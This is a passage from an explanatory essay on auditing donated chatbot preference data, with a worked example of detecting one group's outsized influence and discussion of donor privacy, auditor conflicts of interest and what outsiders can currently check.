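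If a developer only switched off one of these experts, the averaged layers would keep traces of its data. To remove them, the developer would have to average the remaining experts again and retrain the router. Retraining the router used only 5% of the fine-tuning data, so it would be practical to compare the model with and without an expert. When Morrison's team added an expert trained on safety data, the model's safety score rose from 74.9 to 94.0, while its maths score barely changed, from 56.5 to 56.2.

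### One audit from start to finish

Suppose 2,000 people donate 24,000 comparisons of chatbot answers.

1. Before accepting anything, the developer publishes its grounds for rejection and the value tests it will use. It gives each donor a random code and asks about affiliations, which donors may decline to state.
2. It removes 600 comparisons without a valid consent record, 900 copies from linked accounts and 300 that contain other people's private details.
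3. It runs a tool like Movva's. In 3,000 comparisons, one answer brings up animal welfare unasked and the other doesn't, and the answer that does wins 63% of the time. Members of one animal-welfare group made 1,200 of these comparisons and chose that answer 90% of the time. Everyone else chose it 45% of the time.
4. It trains five small models without the batch, five with it, and five with the batch minus the group's 1,200 ratings.
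5. It sets those 1,200 ratings aside and asks a random panel what the default should be. It could instead keep them and limit their weight with a cap or bridging.
6. An outside auditor repeats steps 2 to 4 on the coded data and publishes its own findings beside the developer's.

The published report would include these figures:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Contributors | 2,000 |
| Comparisons received | 24,000 |
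| Share from the most active 1% of contributors | 20% |
| Declared affiliations | Animal-welfare group 15%, farming association 3%, none 62%, declined to say 20% |
| Rejected | 1,800 (7.5%): no consent record 600, copies 900, private details 300 |
| Set aside for a panel | 1,200 (5%): one group's ratings on a contested question |
| Mentions animal welfare unasked | 6% without the batch, 15% with it, 7% with it minus the group's ratings |
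| Flatters the user | 12% without the batch, 13% with it |
| Refuses dangerous requests | 94% without the batch, 94% with it |

With a margin of error of 2.5 points, only the rise from 6% to 15% is clearly real, and the group's ratings account for nearly all of it. That doesn't show the group is wrong about animals, so the developer shouldn't list its ratings as errors. The report should also give the panel's decision and combine very small affiliations so that readers can't identify their members.

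### Privacy and self-interest

To measure activism, a developer needs to know things that donors may not want to share. Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. In hypothetical cases of data sharing, asking for consent, anonymizing the data and removing personal details made sharing more acceptable to participants, but who received the data and why had no detectable effect. Telling donors that their personal details are for an audit may therefore not make them more willing to share.

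An independent body could hold donors' identities and tell the developer only which coded contributions came from the same person. Ferrara and colleagues show that codes are enough to estimate each rater's bias relative to the others', if the raters have judged some of the same comparisons. An auditor could then find an unusual cluster of donors without asking them which groups they belong to. But a file that estimates each donor's leaning on abortion is a record of political opinions, and someone might later match the codes to names. The developer could reduce that risk by deleting the individual estimates after publishing the group figures.

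Self-interest is harder to guard against. Suppose hundreds of donors complain that a chatbot is too quick to defend the company that made it. An auditor paid by the company could reject the complaints as coordinated, on the grounds that they arrived together. A test set in which defending the company counts as correct would make the rejection look scientific.

Publishing the test set and the grounds for rejection in advance makes this harder. The developer should also apply the same checks to ratings from its own staff and contractors, who would probably look coordinated too because they all follow one company guide. Outside auditors need to see both rejected and accepted donations. Because these auditors may depend on the company for access or fees, donors should also be able to publish their own rejected submissions.

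### What outsiders can check today

OpenAI and Anthropic tell users which settings allow training, but neither appears to publish how many people's conversations it trained on, how much of that data came from the heaviest users, or how training on it changed a model's values. As Lambert points out, outsiders also can't check whether models' behavior matches the instructions the companies gave their annotators, because the companies keep their annotation work private.

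Public datasets are easier to examine. Anyone can run Movva's tool on PRISM or Community Alignment. But few public preference datasets identify which rater made each judgement, so it is often impossible to check an individual rater's influence.

Researchers can also look for persona vectors in an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that this method reveals which traits training has encouraged or suppressed, but leaves open whether the findings apply to other models or hold after fine-tuning. The method can't identify which donors' data produced a trait.

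Donors might try to find out whether a developer used their writing by prompting a model to repeat it. Shi and colleagues tried this with the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents, making ten attempts at each. A model trained on the documents reproduced only 1.6% of them, and one that wasn't trained on them reproduced 0.1%. A donor who can't get a chatbot to repeat an essay therefore learns almost nothing about whether the developer trained on it.
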